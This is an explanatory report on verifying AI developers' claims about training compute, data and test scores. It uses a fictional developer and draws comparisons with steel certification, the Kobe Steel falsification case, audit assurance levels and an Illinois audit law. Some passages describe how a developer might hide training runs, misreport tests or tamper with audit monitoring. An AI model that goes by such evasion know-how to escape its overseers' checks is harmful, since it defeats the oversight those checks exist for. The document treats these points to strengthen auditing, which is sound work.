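# Tiered verification of claims about AI training compute, training data and evaluation results

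## Claims, evidence and who vouches for them

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about how much computing power they used to train a model, what data they trained it on, and how it scored in tests. Customers, investors and governments rely on these claims but mostly cannot check them, because the companies hold the records. Tiered verification grades each claim by who vouches for it, from the developer's word alone up to a test that an outsider repeats.

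Suppose a fictional developer, Northmoor, releases a model called Alder with this announcement: "Training Alder took 3.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The training data contained no private messages from our customers. Alder answered 357 of the 500 questions in a public chemistry exam correctly, a score of 71.4%." A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps used in training.

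All three sentences are claims, which from here on means statements by a developer about compute, data or test results that are specific enough to be shown false. The compute claim is false if a full count comes to, say, 5 × 10^25. However, a full count could include or exclude abandoned runs, or the training of an older model from which Alder started, and until Northmoor states its counting rule, nobody can conclusively prove the number wrong. The data claim is more fragile, since a single customer message in the training data would refute it. The exam claim is false if Northmoor's own record of the run shows fewer than 357 correct answers. A score far from 357 on a repeat under the same conditions would cast doubt on the claim, but a small gap proves little because models often answer differently from one run to the next.

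In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised roughly this question for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They asked how developers could move from ethical principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They observed that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology around a manufacturer, not its publicity about safety. They proposed ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware, and OpenAI, where some of the lead authors worked, announced that it would look to adopt several. They found no standard way of measuring or reporting compute, and recommended that at least one laboratory account for the compute used in a single project in great detail. They also conceded that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones the public mostly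 cares about. This is still a problem, and a statement as general as "Alder is safe" does not count as a claim in the sense used here.

### Who makes the statement

Industries that trade in tested goods already have a vocabulary for verifying claims. *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which set most international technical standards. Conformity assessment means showing that an object meets stated requirements, and under the standard an object can be data or a claim as well as a product or material.

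An assessment is first-party when the provider of the object carries it out, as when Northmoor's engineers count their own operations. A consultant who acts for Northmoor and under its control is also doing first-party work, even if the report carries the consultant's name. An assessment is second-party when the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as a hospital does when it tests Alder before buying it. ISO/IEC include regulators who protect consumers among the second parties, because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

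After the assessor has gathered evidence, somebody reviews it, decides whether the object meets the requirements, and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC call the issuing of this statement "attestation". A first-party attestation is a declaration, and a third-party attestation is a certification, unless it concerns the competence of an assessing body, in which case it is an accreditation. There is no separate term for second-party attestation. Everyday usage is looser. Steel mills, for example, issue certificates for their own steel. Below, "certificate" means any document in which a named party states that a named object meets a stated requirement, so the reader has to check which party issued it.

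"Attestation" has a different meaning in computer security. In remote attestation, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues describe it, a machine uses a protected secret key to sign a measurement of its own state, such as which version of a program is running, and a distant party checks the signature. No person reviews evidence or reaches a decision. This report uses "hardware attestation" for the cryptographic kind when the key is inside a chip.

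### How sure the auditor is

An auditor who has studied the records must still say how confident she is, and the accounting profession has two standard ways to do this. Both appear in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial information.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of wrongly passing a materially false statement to an acceptably low level and states her opinion in positive form. In Northmoor's case, the opinion would read, "The compute figure follows the stated counting rule in all material respects." For limited assurance, she accepts a larger risk and words the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the figure departs from the counting rule." Limited assurance involves less work, though the negative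 wording can sound nearly as strong. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, or compare quarterly totals instead of monthly ones. The IAASB therefore requires her to state in the report that the assurance is substantially lower. Limited assurance also ranges from just more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so the summary of the work done matters as much as the label.

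Several more detailed rules carry over well to AI. An auditor may give separate conclusions on separate parts of an announcement, such as reasonable assurance on the exam score and limited assurance on the data. Omissions count as misstatements, so Northmoor would have made one if it had sat the exam ten times and published only the best result. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. If Northmoor has no rule for counting compute, the auditor has no criteria to check its compute claim against. The definitions are stable enough to use, although IAASB (2026) have made narrow amendments related to the use of outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

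*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the idea of explicit levels of assurance. It defines a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for auditing whole companies, described in a separate section below.

### Four tiers

A simpler scale is enough for single claims. The four tiers in the table were created for this reference and don't come from any standard. The entries show what Northmoor and others would have to do for each of Northmoor's claims.

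| Tier | Compute | Data | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare declaration | Northmoor publishes the total | Northmoor publishes the sentence about customer messages | Northmoor publishes 71.4% |
| 2. Declaration with supporting evidence | It adds the number of chips, the running time and the formula | It adds a list of sources and a description of its filters | It adds all 500 answers and the test settings |
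| 3. Independent review of records | An auditor reads the job logs and the chip invoices | An auditor reads the filter logs and opens a sample of stored files | An auditor reads the logs of every exam run |
| 4. Test witnessed or repeated by an outsider | An outsider re-runs part of the training and compares results | An outsider searches the stored data with her own tools | An outsider runs the exam, or watches it and controls which model sits it |

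Tiers 1 and 2 rely on self-declaration. The evidence at tier 2 can be a single line of arithmetic: 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A reader can check the multiplication and ask whether Northmoor has 10,000 such chips, but she has to take on trust that they ran for 100 days and that they were used on Alder. At tier 3 an auditor can investigate both points. Brundage, Avin and colleagues give the example of an auditor who notices that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncovers unreported work.

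A claim can reach tier 3 or 4 only if whoever verifies it is free of the developer's control and has no stake in the result. A regulator can qualify, even though ISO/IEC would classify its work as second-party. Because Northmoor controls the consultant, his report leaves the claim at tier 2.

The tiers rank claims by who vouches for them and on what basis, not by how true they are. Northmoor's unsupported figure may be exactly right, and a witnessed exam may mislead if the company presents a different model from the one it sells. For that reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors, from their second level upwards, to confirm that the model being examined is the one in use. A higher tier still helps, because it removes particular ways of being wrong or dishonest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, concludes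 that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The board lists four routes to such checks: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers fit badly into the tiers, because an employee who contradicts the announcement may discredit a claim at any tier, but a developer cannot plan for this as a step in verification.

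### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Digital records are easy to alter without trace, so outsiders need a way to check whether a file is the same one the developer had last month. Cryptography supplies three tools for this. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits. The word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello", which differs by one bit, gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can quickly repeat the computation, but nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

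A hash alone does not show who computed it, so Northmoor adds a digital signature. Northmoor keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, it computes the file's hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then check the signature against the file and the public key. The check passes only if someone used the private key to sign exactly this file. It still passes if the file contains false claims, or if the signer was a thief who copied the key.

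A commitment is a hash that one party hands over in advance, so that it cannot swap the file later without detection. With Alder's training data it might go like this:

1. Northmoor stores the data as a million numbered files and computes a hash of each.
2. It sends the auditor the list of hashes, about 32 megabytes, and keeps the files to itself.
3. The auditor draws some numbers at random and asks for those files.
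4. She hashes each file that arrives and compares the result with her list. A mismatch means that the file is not the one Northmoor committed to.

If a file is short or easy to guess, its hash can reveal its contents. For example, if Northmoor commits to an exam score out of 500, the auditor can hash all 501 possible scores and see which one matches. Northmoor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and disclosing that number only when it releases the file.

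These steps establish only what Northmoor handed over. If the company left a folder of customer messages out of the million files before step 1, every hash will match even though the data claim is false.

### The arithmetic of a sample

A commitment makes it worthwhile to check a few items in place of all of them. Suppose that a fraction p of the items is false. A random pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

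1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, 299 picks give a 95% chance. With p = 0.1% the auditor needs 2,995 picks, and as a rule of thumb she needs about 3 divided by p. The size of the collection does not appear in the formula: 299 picks serve for ten thousand files or ten billion. (If the auditor never draws the same file twice she does slightly better, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole.)

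The order of events matters because if Northmoor learns the numbers before it commits, it can clean only those 299 files. The auditor must also be able to recognise false items. If she spots only half of them, the effective p falls to 0.5% and she needs 598 picks instead of 299. A clean sample means that if 1% of the items had been false, a check like this one would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one of them. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

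Sampling is a poor way to check Northmoor's claim that its data contains no customer messages. If only one of the million files contains any, a sample of 299 has about a 0.03% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to open 950,000 files for a 95% chance. Sampling suits claims such as "at least 99% of the files are as described", but a claim of zero needs either an automated search of every file or weaker wording.

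The 95% covers one procedure on one list, not whether the list was complete. It is therefore not the auditor's level of assurance, which the IAASB warns is ordinarily unsuited to quantification.

### Verifying a claim and validating it

Everything so far concerns verification, which means finding out whether the developer reported truthfully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define it as confirming whether a specific claim or property is true, and give a training compute figure as an example. Validation means finding out whether a measure means what people infer from it. ISO/IEC draw a related distinction, in which verification confirms the truthfulness of a claim about past events or results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a particular intended use.

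Claims most often fail to match the evidence when they rest on test scores. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes companies that test a model on narrow tasks and then announce broad abilities such as "reasoning". The brief recommends asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Much depends on whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, so a good result supports the claim that the model can serve as a calculator. The same result is weak evidence of intelligence, which is a construct. The brief applies this reasoning to respected tests too, including the science benchmark GPQA and problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving olympiad problems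 does not establish expert mathematical reasoning, which on its account also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking.

If an outsider repeats Alder's chemistry exam and gets 357 again, the score is at tier 4. But if Northmoor's sales staff then advertise that Alder "reasons like a trained chemist", the repeated exam adds very little support for that claim, and further repeats would add none. The claim needs different evidence, for example from laboratory problems that no exam contains.

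Compute raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. People want the figure largely because they take it as a sign of what a model can do, but even an accurate count may be a poor sign of that. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define frontier AI by measured capabilities, which they consider more directly related to risk, rather than by computing power. With the data claim, the difficulty is in the wording. A complete search that finds no customer messages verifies Northmoor's sentence as written. But the search can't support a customer's reading of that sentence as a promise that Alder will never repeat anyone's private information, because the rest of the data may include private messages from people who never dealt with Northmoor.

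## Steel: the four types of inspection certificate

Steel buyers face much the same problem as Northmoor's customers. They can't tell a brittle plate from a sound one by looking, and the mill that made it holds the test records. In Europe, buyer and mill can agree on what the mill must show by naming one of four types of document in the order. These types are defined in EN 10204:2004, a European Committee for Standardization standard for deliveries of metal products. Neither the standard nor the industry guides to it discuss AI, so the comparison with AI developers' claims is this reference's own.

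### One plate, from the melt to the test

Suppose a tank builder orders a plate for the shell of a gas tank that will stand outdoors at temperatures down to −20 °C. The mill melts the steel and pours it into a ladle. Steelmakers call each batch a heat and give it a number. While the steel is still liquid, a worker takes a sample, and a laboratory measures how much carbon, manganese, sulphur and other elements it contains. The result, called the ladle analysis, applies to all the metal from that heat. The mill then casts the steel into slabs, rolls them into plates and marks each plate with its heat number.

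The strength of steel depends on rolling and heat treatment as well as chemistry, so the mill cuts a test piece from a plate and machines it to a standard shape. In a tensile test, a machine pulls the piece until it breaks. If a bar with a cross-section of 200 mm² withstands at most 100,000 newtons, its tensile strength is 500 newtons per mm². The test also measures how far the steel stretches. If two marks start 100 mm apart and are 122 mm apart when the broken halves are fitted back together, the elongation is 22%. In an impact test, a heavy pendulum breaks a small notched bar, and the height of its swing afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed, which is little if the steel is brittle.

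*Directive 2014/68/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), the EU's law on pressure equipment, gives default values for both tests. A steel counts as ductile enough if it stretches by at least 14% and absorbs at least 27 joules. The impact test must take place at or below both 20 °C and the lowest planned operating temperature, which for this tank means −20 °C or colder.

Both tests destroy the test piece, so the mill never sells the exact metal it tested. The results help the tank builder only if she can match the broken bar to the plate in her yard, which she does by the heat number. A worker stamps the plate's identity onto the test piece before it is cut away. If the builder later saws the plate in two, she must copy the number onto the half that lacks it, a step the trade calls transfer of marking. Otherwise, that half can no longer be matched to its test results. Under the directive,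 the builder must be able to identify the material of pressure-bearing components from its arrival until the final test of the finished tank.

### The four documents

EN 10204 mainly distinguishes inspections by which metal the mill checked. *Metallic products* (2004), from the distributor iTeh Standards, presents the standard's definitions of two kinds of inspection. In non-specific inspection, the manufacturer follows its own procedures to check products of the same specification, made by the same process, which are "not necessarily the products actually supplied". In specific inspection, the checks take place before delivery, follow the product specification, and cover the products in the order or a test unit that includes them. For the tank builder, the test unit might be all plates of one thickness from one heat.

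The first three columns below follow the standard, and the last is an interpretation.

| Type | Contents | Who vouches | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, declaration of compliance with the order | A statement that the products meet the order, without test results | The manufacturer | A mill that later denies having promised compliance |
| 2.2, test report | The same statement, with results from non-specific inspection | The manufacturer | A mill that has no results to show for this kind of product |
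| 3.1, inspection certificate | The same statement, with results from specific inspection | The manufacturer, through an authorised inspector independent of the manufacturing department | Results from some other batch, provided the mill's records and markings are honest |
| 3.2, inspection certificate | The same statement, with results from specific inspection | The mill's independent inspector, jointly with the buyer's authorised inspector or one designated by official regulations | A mill that invents or swaps results without an outsider's help or mistake |

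A 2.2 is easy to overrate because its strength and elongation figures can all be correct even though none were measured on the buyer's plate. A 3.1 gives figures for the delivery itself, but the person who validates them still works for the mill, and only a 3.2 involves someone from outside.

Older certificates can be misread because the 1991 edition used similar numbers differently. Its types 3.1.A and 3.1.C correspond to today's 3.2, and only its 3.1.B corresponds to today's 3.1. The 2004 edition is still current, and its listing shows a decision to confirm it in February 2026, although DIN's *Metallic products*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, records a revision project that began in October 2021.

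Steel often reaches its user through a dealer, or stockist. Under EN 10204, a stockist may pass on the mill's document or a copy of it, but may change only the quantity, and only when selling part of a batch. The stockist must also make sure the document can still be matched to the steel it covers.

### What the outside inspector does

An independent inspection company, such as LRQA, often acts as the outside party for a 3.2 certificate. LRQA's *Understanding EN 10204* (2023) describes the work. The inspector visits the mill, looks over the plate, checks some of its dimensions and traces its heat number back to the ladle analysis. He then selects enough material for the tests and makes sure the pieces are marked with the plate's identity and a test stamp before they leave for the laboratory. This prevents the mill from secretly testing a better piece of steel.

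Next he goes to the test house, which may be a department of the mill separate from production or an accredited subcontractor. He watches the tensile, impact and other mechanical tests and compares the results with the specification. If everything passes, he returns to the mill, countersigns the certificate and stamps the plate. ABS, another inspection body, describes much the same visits and witnessed tests in *EN 10204 Material Verification*.

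However, the inspector does not witness everything recorded on a 3.2 certificate. LRQA accepts the mill's own 3.1 certificate as evidence of the ladle analysis, and its inspector checks chemistry and heat treatment by reviewing documents. A mill could therefore misreport the chemistry without the inspector noticing, unless the error also showed up in the mechanical tests.

The label 3.2 is sometimes attached to much less work than this. In *EN 10204 Type 3.2 certification getting complex?*, Thompson, a senior surveyor at LRQA, complains that clients have asked test houses to add "EN 10204 3.2" to their own reports. A test house can measure a bar accurately without knowing which plate it came from, and it is neither the manufacturer nor an inspector entitled to sign a 3.2. Thompson also rejects the "paperwork review", in which an outsider reads a stockist's documents and certifies the metal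 without tracing or testing it. He cites a quality manager whose overseas suppliers sent pipes and fittings that met the specification on paper but failed in the laboratory. Some of the certificates had been changed, and some carried a certifying authority's mark without its permission. LRQA sells the fuller inspection and so gains from a strict reading of the standard, but Thompson's objection to the test-house label follows directly from the definition of a 3.2. He doesn't estimate how common the abuses are.

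A stockist who only saws up plate that came with a 3.1 certificate has not changed the metal's properties, so LRQA does not treat the stockist as a manufacturer and will not endorse a true 3.2 certificate. LRQA will instead trace the plate, witness new tests and certify it to the "intent of" 3.2, but some buyers refuse that label.

### How the pressure rules decide the type

The directive sorts pressure equipment into categories I to IV by pressure, size and the fluid inside. For every material, the equipment maker must obtain a document in which the material's manufacturer affirms that the material meets a specification. For the main pressure-bearing parts of equipment in categories II, III and IV, the document must be a certificate of specific product control, so a type 2.1 or 2.2 document is not enough.

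The *PED 2014/68/EU Guidelines* (2016), from the Working Group "Pressure", which advises the European Commission on the directive, explain how to apply this. The main pressure-bearing parts are those that enclose the pressure or are essential to the equipment's integrity, such as the tank builder's shell plate. The welding wire that joins the shell needs only a 2.2, which may give typical values from routine quality control.

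Whether a 3.1 is enough for the plate depends on the mill's quality system. If a competent body established in the EU has certified that system, after an assessment that specifically covered materials, the law presumes that the mill's own certificates are sound. The Working Group expect a system of at least the ISO 9001 type, the common international standard for quality management, and want the tank builder to keep evidence of the certification. The presumption does not cover a mill without a certified system, so its plate seems to need a 3.2. A buyer may always accept a higher type than the rules require.

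The danger posed by the part thus determines whether someone must test the actual batch, and the mill's quality system determines whether an outsider must vouch for the results. This makes certification cheaper, because outsiders check the mill's procedures periodically instead of checking every delivery. The reliability of a 3.1 certificate also depends on how well those procedures worked on the day the mill tested the plate.

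Good test results cannot replace the manufacturer's own statement. A trader might buy plate that a mill has tested only for chemistry, do the mechanical tests himself and certify that the plate meets a specification. The Working Group reject his certification, even if he records the tests on an EN 10204 certificate, because he took no part in making the steel.

### Kobe Steel

In October 2017 Kobe Steel, Japan's third-biggest steelmaker, disclosed that its employees had been falsifying inspection data. Kobe Steel (2018) later confirmed that some had altered measurements to fit customers' specifications and others had made up results for products that nobody had measured. The company first counted 525 affected customers, from a review of one year's shipments, and later added 163 more. Most had bought aluminium or copper, and only 24 of the first 525 were customers of the iron and steel business.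 Bloomberg's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct Cases* reported that the practice went back decades.

Kobe Steel discovered the falsification through its own records. According to Kobe Steel (2017), a stainless-wire company in the group was found in June 2016 to have broken Japan's law on industrial standards. Auditors in the iron and steel business then started comparing test reports with the raw test data. In August 2017 head office asked the whole group to check a year of shipments in this way, and by the end of that month the aluminium and copper business had found the false figures. But employees at one aluminium plant interfered with the check, and Kobe Steel handed the investigation to a committee of outside lawyers.

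Kobe Steel's reports refer to customers' specifications and Japanese standards rather than to EN 10204, but the safeguard that failed, an inspector independent of production, is the one a 3.1 certificate depends on. At the plants concerned, quality control and quality assurance were in the same department, and employees moved between manufacturing and quality jobs during their careers. Quality staff could also change test data already in the system. Outside certification had not exposed the problem either. AP's *Kobe Steel Loses Quality Seal on Copper* (2017) reported that Japan's quality assurance agency withdrew its certification of some copper tubes only after the disclosure. An outsider who watched the tests and recorded the results himself would have made both kinds of falsification harder, though only for the batches he attended.

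Customers could still test the metal they had. East Japan Railway found that 1.6% of its 2,941 axle boxes fell short of the national standard, according to CGTN's *Kobe Steel’s scandal involves Japan’s iconic bullet train*. Some were 0.4% weaker than the standard required, but the railway saw no safety hazard. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula reported that Central Japan Railway found 310 substandard parts and planned to replace them at the next regular inspection.

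Such tests show whether a surviving part meets the standard today, but they can't recover a measurement that nobody took. For some products, Kobe Steel could give customers only estimates. Kobe Steel's *Update on safety verification status concerning improper conduct* (November 2017) listed 317 customers that had completed their safety checks and 111 that had found no problem so far but were still checking. For another 46, the assurance was Kobe Steel's own technical opinion. Kobe Steel's *Update on Safety Verification* (March 2019) reported no safety problems, or no immediate ones, for all 688 customers. These checks covered safety, but the false claims were about specifications. An axle box that is 0.4% too weak may be safe, but a certificate that it meets the standard is still false.

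### Where the types fit the four tiers

A 2.1 certificate is a tier 1 claim, a declaration without evidence. A 2.2 certificate barely qualifies as tier 2, because its evidence comes from other metal. The equivalent would be Northmoor supporting Alder's exam score with the answers of an earlier model built the same way.

A 3.1 also belongs in tier 2, although it establishes much more than a 2.2, because the tiers depend mainly on who vouches for a claim and the mill employs the inspector. The tiers don't separate evidence about the object itself from evidence about a similar one, so a reader of an AI developer's claim has to check that separately. Certification of the mill's quality system makes a 3.1 more credible but leaves it in tier 2, because the certifier examined the mill's procedures and did not inspect the plate.

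No type in EN 10204 matches tier 3, an independent review of records. The closest practice is the paperwork review that Thompson refuses to recognise. A new test uses up only a small piece of metal, so steel buyers have little reason to rely on records alone. Digital evidence does not always have this advantage.

A 3.2 certificate comes closest to tier 4 when an independent inspector has witnessed the tests, although the inspector may have checked the chemistry only by reviewing records. If the buyer's own employee signs as the second inspector, the certificate is a valid 3.2 but doesn't meet tier 4, which requires an outsider with no stake in the result. The buyer's stake will usually make the inspector stricter, but a buyer such as a tank builder who is late with an order may want the plate to pass.

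## A four-level scale for auditing AI developers, and the laws that require audits

AI developers change their products often and keep some in-house, so a certificate for one model can quickly go out of date or miss the model that matters. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain work from such audits. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

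The levels rate whole audits, while the four tiers rate the support for individual claims, so a single audit can leave a developer's claims at different tiers.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

The main reason to audit whole companies rather than single models is to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions drawn by treating a part as the whole. Suppose an auditor spends a month examining Alder, Northmoor's public model, and finds its safeguards sound. Northmoor's engineers also use an internal version of Alder that has no safeguards and can change the company's own code. The auditor's finding is correct for the public model, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to Northmoor as a whole. Similar errors arise when a company changes a model's tools or filters after the audit, or protects its public service well but leaves the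 trained model's files exposed.

To guard against such errors, the auditor looks at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because an undisclosed training run leaves a gap in compute accounting, the tally of how the company has used its computing power.

If Northmoor's 10,000 chips run all year at 40% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, they perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations. Training Alder took 3.5 × 10^25 of these, and the records show another 6 × 10^25 for serving customers. That leaves 3.1 × 10^25, nearly enough to train a second Alder, and the auditor can ask what they were used for. But the estimate is rough. If the chips averaged 35% of top speed, half of the gap disappears, so a serious attempt to account for the operations needs detailed logs.

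### What an auditor can find at each level

An AAL-1 audit examines one system and typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API (a software interface) and can switch some safety filters on and off. She runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and interviews key staff. She can find abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But she accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it, and would miss hidden systems or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit.

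An AAL-2 audit takes at least months and covers the company's wider practices. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, records of past incidents, and the company's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. She interviews staff in several departments to learn how they make decisions in practice, and bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathered herself. She can therefore detect negligence and selective reporting of test results.

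However, she can find problems only in what she checks. If Northmoor ran 40 internal tests and misreported four, an auditor who repeats ten at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. At AAL-2 she also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, and she could miss a long-running cover-up or a training run that Northmoor never disclosed.

AAL-3 audits largely do without that assumption. The lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists, and may examine any system, record or decision. Software monitors continuously for changes, and a certificate stops being valid when something material changes. The audit should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. A company could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring system or colluding with others, so Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very sceptical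 party to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is meant to detect even small hidden training runs by a well-funded organisation that is trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected teams work continuously, inspect buildings without warning, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company has not accounted for. This level is modelled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. Even AAL-4 could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

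### Compute, data and test results on the scale

The table shows what each level involves for the three kinds of claim in Northmoor's announcement. Each level includes all the access the auditor has at the level below.

| Level | Compute | Data | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about its training process | The same statements | The auditor's own tests, run through the API |
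| AAL-2 | Records of how the company allocated its computing power, and samples of training logs | Subsets of the training data | A repeat of some of the company's internal tests, and samples of its testing logs |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance, and automated monitoring of use | The training data | Continuous automated monitoring of how the models behave |
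| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, and hardware attestation | Direct inspection of the training data by several audit teams | Verification by several teams that do not depend on each other |

Cryptographic provenance is evidence of where a record or model came from, protected by tools such as hashes and signatures. One example is a proof that a particular training run produced a particular model. An auditor might check this proof by re-running parts of the training run.

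At AAL-1, Northmoor's claims about compute and data remain self-declarations. The exam score may not move up a tier either, because an auditor who runs her own tests doesn't check Northmoor's 71.4%. AAL-2 is the first level whose method includes repeating the company's own tests. Claims about the tests she repeats reach tier 4, and her review of compute records and data samples can bring the compute and data claims to tier 3. At AAL-3, the compute claim can reach tier 4 if she re-runs part of the training.

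### Why the recommendation stops at AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, largely for practical reasons. AAL-1 already matched the best existing practice in January 2026, and they forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 then looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They tentatively forecast that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

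The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. It also warns that demanding more than auditors can deliver could encourage corner-cutting.

This is a reasonable order for building a new profession, but the recommended levels are designed mainly to catch errors. An AAL-2 report should do little to reassure someone who suspects Northmoor of lying, because the auditor has assumed that Northmoor is not lying.

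### When lack of access is itself a grade

A team at Carnegie Mellon University treats missing evidence differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give each AI system one of four overall ratings:

1. The assessor did not have adequate access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
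4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

To choose among the last three, the assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to users and collects the data, code and documentation. She then grades each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI at all to monitoring after release. Each stage gets separate grades for the process and the results, because neither alone fully indicates quality.

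The AALs measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas the Carnegie Mellon ratings measure how good the system is. Northmoor could withhold its training logs and still receive a favourable AAL-1 conclusion, since that level does not include them. An assessor who needed the logs could give only the first Carnegie Mellon rating. Brundage and colleagues want the text of the audit report to list anything excluded and explain why. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. The Carnegie Mellon ratings make a refusal harder to overlook, because even a reader who sees only the grade will learn of it.

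Kim and colleagues tried their method on two tools. One tagged business documents, and the company had already withdrawn it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts and describe the evidence as exploratory. Neither tool comes close to a frontier model in scale or secrecy, so it is unclear how well the method would work at a company like Northmoor.

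### What Illinois requires

Developers don't have to follow either scale, but Illinois will soon require some developers to undergo some kind of audit. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill had passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

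The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. The audit rule covers only developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above the compute threshold at a handful and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. The EU's compute threshold, covered in the next section, is ten times lower.

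Alder, at 3.5 × 10^25 operations, would not bring Northmoor under the Act. A weakness of the rule is that whether a company needs an auditor depends on a compute figure that no auditor has yet checked. If a developer counts 9 × 10^25 operations for its largest model when the true total is 1.1 × 10^26, the Act assigns no outside auditor to find the mistake.

A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act defines catastrophic risks as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage, for example when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon.

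Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditors' methods, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

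Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Breaking the law can cost a developer up to $3 million per violation, as CBS News reported, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

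In this report's terms, Illinois requires tier 3, an independent review of non-public records. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat or witness a test, and it sets no level of assurance. It also does not cover most of what Northmoor announced. Developers do not have to publish their compute totals or describe their training data. The Act covers test results only as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, so it would cover a test of whether Alder helps people make nerve gas but not an ordinary chemistry exam.

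The Act also lets companies largely set their own standard. It lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but lets the developer choose those thresholds. An auditor may therefore correctly confirm that a company has followed a framework that requires little of it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected for a different reason. CBS News quoted its representative's complaint that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

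### California, the White House and Congress

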